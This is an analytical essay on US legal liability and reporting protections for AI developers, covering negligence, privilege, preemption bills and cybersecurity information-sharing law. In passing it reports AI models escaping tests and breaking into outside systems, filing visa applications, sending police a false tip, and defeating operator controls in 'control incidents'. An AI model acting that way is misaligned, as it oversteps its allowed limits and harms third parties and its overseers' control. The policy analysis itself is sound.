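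US courts often decide what a careful company would have done by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. An evaluation makes these quantities easier to estimate, though nobody can put exact numbers on a poisoning. Suppose the second test showed that a known jailbreak still worked one time in fifty, and an engineer had written that a stronger filter would take another week. The victims' lawyers would show the jury the test result as evidence of the probability of harm and the engineer's note as evidence of the burden.

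Victims can also claim that the model is a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let such a claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the developer was liable, and the case concerned harm to the app's own user. A claim over a general-purpose model that a criminal misused would be harder to win.

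Plaintiffs can get the evaluation file through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A judge can order the lawyers to keep hazardous details secret, but the jury can still see them. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve its records. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion.

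If the company strengthens its filter after the poisoning, federal evidence rules bar the victims from using that change to prove that the old filter was negligent. This protection does not cover a test that the company ran before anyone was hurt.

The government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep classified results out of court, even if the developer wants to show them to the jury. The nuclear agency's assessments and the new federal process for measuring cyber abilities are secret, so a developer might be unable to use some of the best evidence that it acted carefully.

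#### Punitive damages

Compensation covers the victims' losses. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant, and usually require much worse conduct than carelessness. In California, where several leading developers are based, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety.

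Test results can supply that evidence, as they did in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto had caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous in fairly slow collisions, and there was evidence that the company could have fixed it cheaply but delayed. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award.

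The developer in the toxin example is in a much better position than Ford because it tightened the safeguards and tested again. Its risk would rise sharply if managers had released the model over their own evaluators' written objections. The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be valid, though after a mass poisoning the compensation alone could be enormous.

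Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, proposes letting courts award punitive damages for the risk an AI developer took, without proof of malice. His proposal, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, would apply when an AI system does limited harm but could have caused a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The developer's own evaluations might be the main evidence of how large that risk was.

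### Why refusing to test is also risky

Avoiding tests is a poor way for a developer to limit its liability for negligence, because a jury can ask what a careful company would have found out. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that its competitors don't test either.

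Product liability law is similar. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field and has a duty to test its products. But many courts don't treat failure to test as a separate claim. Victims still have to prove that the product or its warnings were inadequate, and that a proper test would have revealed the danger.

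The largest developers test for these risks, which makes it harder for any one of them to justify not testing. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, have legal force because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. They have less force where they are unsettled, as they are for uplift, and Calo says that negligence is harder to prove while norms of AI safety are still emerging.

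Good records can also help the defence. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear-security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. These were professional opinions, not a comparison of verdicts, but they are plausible. In the toxin example, the company could use a dated record of the bad result, the repair, the second test and the reasons for release to show a jury that it took the danger seriously. As with the cyber-test records, this works only if the company acted on what it found.

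Publishing test results can shift some responsibility to others. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card" that describes how it performed in tests. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* explains that these cards serve mainly as evidence and are not normally grounds for a lawsuit in themselves. If a card shows that a model is worse at spotting certain kinds of harmful content, a victim might argue that a business should have known not to build a companion app on that model. But a false or misleading card can itself create liability under the Federal Trade Commission Act and lead to civil penalties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

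### What legal privilege keeps confidential

Having lawyers run a test is rarely a good way for a company to keep a bad result out of court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer can refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about the toxin test, but she has to answer if the victims' lawyers ask her what the model did.

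A separate rule protects "work product", which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia read this rule narrowly in a case over a data breach at Capital One. It ordered the bank to hand over a report on the breach that the bank's outside lawyers had commissioned from the security firm Mandiant. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit.

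Most AI evaluations have a weaker claim to protection than that report. Developers run them to decide whether to release a model, and copying a lawyer into the emails doesn't change that purpose. They also usually run them before anyone has been hurt or has threatened to sue.

A lawyer could write a separate memo on whether the toxin transcripts create liability, and hire an outside biologist to explain them to her. The memo would probably be privileged, and the biologist's advice to her might be too, but the transcripts would not be. To keep the memo privileged, the company would have to restrict who reads it, which could make the model harder to fix if the memo contains information the engineers need.

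A developer that shows the memo to federal testers could also lose the privilege, because most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shares a privileged document with an agency can't then withhold it from private plaintiffs. Since 1970 some courts have recognised a privilege for honest self-criticism, originally for hospital staff reviewing patients' care, but many have rejected it and the Supreme Court has never adopted it.

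A developer that wants real confidentiality for its test results would therefore need a new statute. Privilege also does not allow a developer that withholds a bad result to publish a system card falsely implying the opposite.

### OpenAI's two proposals

OpenAI has twice asked the White House to link federal testing to relief from liability. Lehane (2025) made the first request in the company's 13 March 2025 suggestions for the administration's AI Action Plan. He proposed a voluntary partnership, overseen by the Commerce Department, through which the government would learn about risks and evaluate models. In return, participating companies would get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

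His only example was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill the previous September.

Lehane made the second request in the October 2025 letter that also asked for export authorisations. This time he named CAISI, as the federal testing centre was then called, and asked the government to work with Congress to offer "liability protections such as preemption of state laws and regulations" on "frontier model security and safety" to companies that "partner with the CAISI". Adding "safety" made the request broader. Congress also now had a state law to override, because California had enacted its frontier transparency act a month earlier.

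Neither text specifies what a company would have to do as a partner. A developer could perhaps sign an agreement, release a model that did badly in the tests, and keep its protection. The texts also do not require it to submit every new model or fix what the testers find. Congress could add such conditions, but OpenAI did not propose them.

It is also unclear what victims would lose. Negligence is a general rule that applies to builders and bus companies as well as AI developers, so if Congress preempted only laws specific to frontier models, the people poisoned in the example would keep their main claim. But the words "including" and "such as" leave room for further protections, and Lehane's stated reason in both documents is the uncertainty that "some state-based liability regimes" create. This suggests that OpenAI wanted relief from liability as well as paperwork.

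In the October letter, Lehane also made two related requests that have received less attention. He asked that any new federal rules include safe harbours for companies that comply with recognised standards, and that NIST create a "presumption of adequacy", so that regulators could treat companies that follow its risk framework as meeting their core obligations. Both would protect a company because of how it manages risk, which is a better basis than membership of a partnership, provided that the standards are good.

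### Bills in Congress and the states

The proposals lawmakers have discussed since then differ in what they would require of developers. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House draft of June 2026, would preempt state frontier-safety laws for three years. In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked on the draft with Republican Jay Obernolte, said it "establishes real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

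Senate majority leader John Thune and senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different arrangement, under which developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

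The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so the bill's effect on victims was unclear. If people harmed by a model could sue over a breach of the new duty, the bill might help them more than existing state law does. If only the government could enforce the duty and the bill also overrode state negligence claims, victims could be left with no legal remedy.

Anthropic's bill became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The bill would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its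 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, 2026). Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) said this would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. This criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, since most of the state frontier laws and bills that disclose.io reviewed use almost the same threshold. The draft's requirement that the danger be imminent is a more serious problem. An evaluation might show that a model would help poisoners without showing that anyone is about to use it that way, and the government might then be unable to act on the result.

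A narrower proposal, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other "learned professionals" make errors using AI. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model's design and performance. The text on congress.wiki would preempt state claims over such errors but preserve claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use. The bill would not protect the developer in the toxin example, because the poisoner is not a professional serving a client.

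Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a US law that treats a bad test result as a reason for leniency. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation through red-teaming or other testing. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defence protects companies from state penalties but not from lawsuits by victims. The Act also deals mainly with AI built for intentional misuse, such as unlawful discrimination.

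MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes proposals in some other states that would give safe harbours to companies that follow practices such as those in NIST's framework. Bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere would instead treat AI as a product, so developers could be liable for unreasonably dangerous designs or inadequate warnings.

| Proposal | Who is protected | From what | In return for what | What claims remain |
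|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Companies in a voluntary federal partnership | State rules on frontier model security, and possibly more | Taking part | General negligence and product claims, unless Congress removed them |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Companies that partner with CAISI | State laws on frontier security and safety, and possibly more | Partnership, with no required test result | General negligence and product claims, unless Congress removed them |
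| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers | State frontier-safety laws, for three years | Risk plans, incident reports and outside audits | Federal penalties and court orders for breaking the new duties |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | State AI laws | A duty of care and possible blocks on release | Undecided |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Frontier developers | Some state laws, and federal blocks on release without proof of imminent catastrophe | New federal oversight | Depends on the rewritten preemption clause |
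| RISE Act, 2025 | Developers of AI that professionals use | Claims over errors in professional services | Publishing information about the model | Fraud, knowing misrepresentation and non-professional use |
| Texas law, in force | Companies accused by the state attorney general | State penalties under the Act | Finding the violation themselves, for example by red-teaming | Private lawsuits under other laws |

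A bill that preempts state AI rules may still do little to shield developers from liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) analyses a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn called the Trump America AI Act. The draft would preempt certain state rules but let states pass stronger protections, and its savings clause, which lists the laws it leaves alone, may preserve much of state consumer-protection law. It would also impose a new duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm, so they could face more liability than they do now.

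A US liability shield would not bind courts abroad. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A US developer that sells in the EU may therefore have to produce its evaluation file there.

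### The case for keeping developers liable

The Trump administration opposes most new AI rules and has presented liability as the alternative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

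This position is compatible with some kinds of preemption. Congress could replace state safety regulations with a single federal rule and still let victims sue developers for negligence. The position is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's request if "liability protections" means protection from victims' lawsuits, because an administration that relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe would undermine its own policy by restricting them.

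It also assumes that existing law is strong enough. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage or how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, said it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) supports liability but proposes three changes to make it work.

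Weil had defended state liability law a year earlier, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, supported the ban, arguing that conflicting state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers, and that AI norms were too new for courts to apply ordinary injury law. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that the ban threatened to replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". Courts have often had to decide what counts as reasonable care with a new technology, as in the tugboat case, though Frazier had a point about unsettled norms.

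Some legislators want to make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal claim over harm from AI products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court, according to the sponsors' summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. The sponsors expect the threat of liability to make companies design their products safely. The bill doesn't prescribe steps that developers must take, so a company would get no automatic credit for having run a particular test.

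Trahan went further on 7 October 2026 with a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, as her press release on Targeted News Service announced. It would hold developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and Stanciuc. (The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents would excuse a developer that took reasonable precautions.)

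Trahan's two drafts are compatible. The June draft would replace state regulation with federal duties, and the CLAIM Act concerns who pays for harm. Together they would give developers one set of safety rules, but developers who followed those rules could still have to pay victims.

The CLAIM Act would also make test results less decisive in court, because developers would be liable however careful they were. Victims wouldn't need an evaluation report to prove carelessness, though they might still want one to prove causation or to seek punitive damages. But the draft concerns harm by AI agents, such as a break-in that a model carries out on its own. It might not cover the toxin example, in which the model gives advice and a human commits the crime.

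### Do military contracts already protect AI companies?

A developer that sells to the armed forces may already have a defence created by the courts rather than Congress. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned in a crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that state law can't hold a contractor liable for design defects in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

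The worry is that AI companies could use this defence to avoid compensating people injured by their models. Koesters and Lemons, in *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, think it offers contractors meaningful protection but fits AI badly. The government usually specifies what an AI system should do, not how it should work. A model that gives different answers to the same question can't conform to a specification the way a physical part such as a hatch can. The developer also tends to know more than its military customer about how the model fails.

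For the public, the worry seems exaggerated. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to is not military equipment built to government specifications, even if federal experts tested it before release, so the victims in the toxin example would not face this defence. The defence could matter to soldiers or civilians harmed by a model that a developer had adapted for the military.

Government work also exposes companies to new kinds of lawsuits. Koesters and Lemons warn that statements about a model's abilities, accuracy or human controls can lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that deceive the government to get paid. Company insiders can bring these cases on the government's behalf, and an internal evaluation that contradicted what the company told the government would be valuable evidence.

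The Supreme Court included a duty to warn in *Boyle* because a contractor protected from lawsuits might otherwise keep quiet about risks, a problem that OpenAI's proposals leave unresolved. A contractor that hides a bad test result loses the defence, and Congress could attach the same condition to any AI liability shield. But the duty covers only dangers the contractor actually knows about, so Congress would also have to require testing.

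## Protection for reporting and sharing what tests find

A company that tells the government or a competitor about a bad test result loses some control over who else learns of it and what they do with it. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration tried to get more companies to report, first by warning them and later by offering leniency. The leniency concerns cybersecurity, as does the main federal law that protects companies when they share this kind of information. Both offer almost no protection to a developer that finds its model can help someone make a toxin. The law is due to expire on 11 December.

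### What can follow from a report

The most direct risk of reporting is that an agency acts on the report. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models followed another company's report of a jailbreak, and a developer's own report could have the same effect. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details help prevent further incidents, but they could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

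A report to a federal agency also becomes a government record, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. To keep it from being released, the company would rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most evaluation files should pass that test if the company gets the promise in writing. The exemption is less certain to protect a university or charity that evaluates models, because a court might not regard its findings as commercial.

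OpenAI has asked for data that companies share with CAISI, the federal testing centre, to be exempt from disclosure. The centre can promise confidentiality, but only Congress can create a new exemption. Since 2009, any statute creating one has had to refer expressly to the Freedom of Information Act's provision on exemptions. Exemption 4 probably covers much of the material already, so for most developers the gain from a new exemption would be certainty.

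Sharing test findings with competitors raises antitrust questions. If one developer warns another about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, customers are unlikely to be harmed. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the two developers might also agree to hold back their next models until both have fixed the problem. That might be sensible, but rivals would be agreeing to delay products, and a customer could sue for triple damages. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned exchange, though its answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

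State law can penalise a company for reporting late or falsely. California's frontier transparency act gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Under California's law, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

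These duties rarely apply to a test result on its own. California, for example, counts a model's deception of its developer as an incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. The greater danger is that a developer's confidential reports contradict its public statements. If a developer tells federal officials that its model gives real help with a toxin while its published system card implies the opposite, the confidential report is good evidence that the public statement was false.

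### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with most of these problems for one kind of information. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government, despite any other law. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system, such as a software flaw, a way to get past a security control, or the harm an attack has caused.

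The Act gives companies that share this information several protections:

- Nobody can sue them for sharing or receiving it in the way the Act requires.
- Federal agencies must withhold it from people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and state and local disclosure laws don't apply to it either.
- Federal and state regulators can't use it in enforcement actions over a company's lawful activities, though it can inform new rules on the security of computer systems.
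- Competitors can exchange it for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. Price-fixing and exchanges about future competitive plans stay illegal.
- Giving it to the government doesn't waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.

In return, the company must have a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. To be immune from lawsuits over what it sends to the government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's designated channel. A developer that emails an indicator to NIST's testing centre would probably keep the protection from public disclosure, but not the immunity.

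The immunity covers only the act of sharing information. If a developer's model breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, the Act bars lawsuits over the technical details the developer shares, but the stranger can still sue over the break-in. The Act also lets officials use shared indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This is welcome for most companies because they are reporting what somebody else did to them, but a developer whose own model did the hacking could be handing over evidence against itself.

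#### How much companies used it

The Department of Homeland Security's sharing programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, passes indicators between computers within minutes. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Legal protection was clearly not enough to keep the programme busy. But the figures are weak evidence of whether companies found that protection inadequate, because much of the drop came after one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The figures also leave out what companies share directly with each other, which the Act protects too.

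Companies seem to value the Act anyway. In November 2026, 35 industry groups pressed Congress to renew its liability protections, according to *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Another reason to value the Act has little to do with reporting. It also protects companies that monitor networks for defensive purposes and might otherwise break wiretapping rules by doing so, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (Reuters, 2026).

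#### Repeated expiry

Congress let the Act expire as scheduled on 30 September 2025, then revived it for a few months at a time. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that the protections lapsed again in January 2026. If so, Congress must have restored them since, because in November both Reuters and DiMolfetta described the Act as still in force. The current extension ends on 11 December, according to 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*.

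Information that a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected after the Act expires. The uncertainty mainly affects future sharing, since a lawyer can't easily approve a year-long arrangement under a law that may expire within days.

### From warnings to leniency

President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began its work in October 2026 by demanding that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. The demand came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications on a live government website. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

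No rule backed the warning. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October and had 120 days from then to settle how the government should handle AI. New laws and rules were not discussed at the meeting, but Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was put in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

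Even an honest company may not know whether "immediately" means immediately after an incident or immediately after discovering it. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before the company knew about the tip. A deadline that runs from discovery would excuse that time, but it would also reward a company for monitoring its tests poorly.

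The day after the October meeting, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and NIST issued voluntary guidance on what developers should do when something goes wrong while they train or test AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident, and sets up channels for reporting both to the three agencies. Under the guidance, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and write a report afterwards.

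This is the most useful federal guidance so far for a developer that wants to report its test results. But it recommends keeping very candid records, and because it is voluntary, it can't give those records any legal protection.

The task force changed its approach on 12 November. It recommended that agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It also wanted clearer, less duplicative reporting requirements and more protection for critical infrastructure operators against punitive action by regulators.

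A White House memo dated 7 December made much of this an instruction to agencies. They must "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo also covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

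In November the task force recommended that regulators be lenient for at least a year. The year in the December memo is the time agencies have to act, according to 정. A company that reports an incident during that year therefore can't assume that its regulator has already changed its policy.

### Does the leniency cover a developer's own tests?

News reports disagree about who the November recommendation was for. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes it as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* also says it is meant for AI companies. Newsroom America describes it as relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks.

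The second reading fits the administration's account better, because the statement that Reuters reported mentions legal relief only for infrastructure providers. According to the statement, Michael discussed standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and the task force separately discussed how critical infrastructure providers could come forward about vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences".

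The December memo seems to be broader. The instruction that Geller quotes is about cybersecurity and neither names nor excludes AI developers. 정 says it would help individuals and companies that discover a vulnerability or incident and voluntarily report it so that the damage can be repaired or prevented. On that description, a developer could qualify for reporting a cybersecurity finding, including one from its own tests. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026) says the administration particularly wants information from sectors such as power, water, health and transport, so agencies may well write their policies with companies in those sectors in mind.

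The coverage of a test result therefore depends on what the test found:

| What the developer found | 2015 Act | December 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Its model discovered a flaw in another company's software | Covered | Covered |
| Its model escaped from a test and broke into someone's system | Covers sharing the technical details, not liability for the break-in | Probably covered |
| Its model got around controls inside the test and affected nobody else | Arguable | Unclear |
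| A jailbreak gets past the model's safety filter | Doubtful, unless it also exposes data or systems | Unclear |
| Its model gives real help with a toxin | Not covered | Not covered |

"Covered" in the last column means that an agency's review should deal with such reports, not that the company is already safe.

Software flaws are the easiest case, and they have their own federal channel. The White House created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle under June's Executive Order 14409 to share vulnerabilities that advanced AI models find, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

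The escape is a harder case because the developer is reporting an attack by its own model. Agencies could reasonably decide that leniency is for victims, or that it should cover anyone who owns up quickly. October's federal guidance may also matter, because it treats the AI system as the source of a control incident and a computer system as the target of a cybersecurity incident. The two can overlap, as they did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But if a model defeats its controls without reaching anyone else's computer, an agency could decide there was no cybersecurity incident to be lenient about. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of that kind of control incident unless the developer reports it.

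The toxin result falls outside both protections because it doesn't concern computer security. A developer can still report it confidentially and rely on Exemption 4, but no comparable law stops a regulator from using the report or protects the developer if it warns its competitors. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a reporting system with a wider scope. A company that found a dangerous capability during development would tell a government coordinator, who would assess the report and pass it to the agencies and companies able to respond. The federation's example is a model that can exploit software flaws, but the system is meant to cover other capabilities too. The coordinator would need authority to promise confidentiality for biology findings, and the 2015 Act doesn't provide that authority.

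The memo can only affect what federal agencies do, regardless of who qualifies. It can't stop a victim from suing, a state from enforcing its reporting deadlines, or Congress from investigating. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, plan to investigate AI companies over hacks their models carried out during testing.

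As far as the published accounts show, the task force's leniency also does not cover antitrust. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is one of its four leaders and could tell developers which exchanges of information his agency would regard as safe. Clear advice on sharing jailbreaks and biological test results would be useful and would pose little risk to the public, but advice that let developers jointly decide when to release their models would need much more care.

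### What secrecy costs

The case for protecting reports is strongest when nobody would otherwise learn of the problem. A regulator that promises not to punish a company for a near-miss gives up very little, because without the promise it would probably never have heard about the near-miss.

Confidential reporting is a poor substitute for outside scrutiny. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed their models' escapes weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. If companies could satisfy the government with a private report, they would have less reason to publish, and researchers would have less public information. Researchers who can't see earlier results may waste time repeating tests, and can't check whether a company measured uplift properly.

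Disclosure law also lets the public check on the government, which publishes very little about its testing of AI models. Suppose a company warned the federal testing centre that a model could help poisoners, and the centre did nothing before the model was released. If Congress exempted everything companies share with the centre, as OpenAI's request would seem to require, a journalist might be unable to find out about the warning. The working details of a toxin should stay secret, but it is much harder to justify hiding the date of the warning and what officials did about it.

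Congress has written a more careful rule for another kind of report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Courts can't admit the report as evidence, and plaintiffs can't obtain it or any document that the company wrote solely to prepare it. But the company's ordinary records remain available. In the toxin example, this rule would keep the developer's letter to the government out of court but leave the transcripts and the engineers' emails open to the victims. The developer could report candidly, and the victims' case would be no weaker than if the developer had stayed silent.

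That law has barely been tested, since the regulation that would put its reporting duty into effect was still pending in September 2026 (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026). It also relies on mandatory reporting, whereas AI developers have no general federal duty to report what they find. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the Hugging Face intrusion shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, aims to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents.

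The legal protection offered for reporting should depend on whether reporting is compulsory. Under a voluntary system, the government has to offer enough protection to make reporting attractive, and companies can still withhold their worst results. If reporting is compulsory, Congress can limit the protection to what fairness requires, mainly that a company shouldn't have to build the legal case against itself. Congress could also require a public summary of each incident after a fixed delay, with hazardous details removed, and prompt notice to anyone harmed.

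## What similar protections achieved in other fields

US agencies have offered leniency since the 1970s to people and companies that report their own violations, so there is some evidence about how well it works. The most useful examples concern pollution and aviation. Looking for a problem in those fields doesn't usually break the law, whereas evaluating an AI model can. A 2026 British law on testing AI models for child sexual abuse imagery is a closer match, but it is too new to have produced results.

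### Environmental self-audits

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations. An environmental fine normally recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rules and adds a "gravity-based" penalty that depends on how serious the violation was. EPA waives the gravity-based penalty if the company meets all of the policy's conditions, and cuts it by 75% if the company meets all of them except having a systematic way of looking for violations.

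Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, and the gravity-based penalty would be $500,000. If an inspector finds the violation first, the factory pays $700,000. If the factory's own regular audit finds it and the factory meets the other conditions, it pays $200,000. If a worker notices the problem by chance, it pays $325,000.

To qualify for EPA's protections, a company must report the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, usually fix it within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008). It must also find the violation before a regulator likely would have, and not through monitoring that the law already requires. Violations don't qualify if they are repeated, caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. In return, among other benefits, EPA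 loosely assures the company that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution and undertakes not to ask routinely for audit reports.

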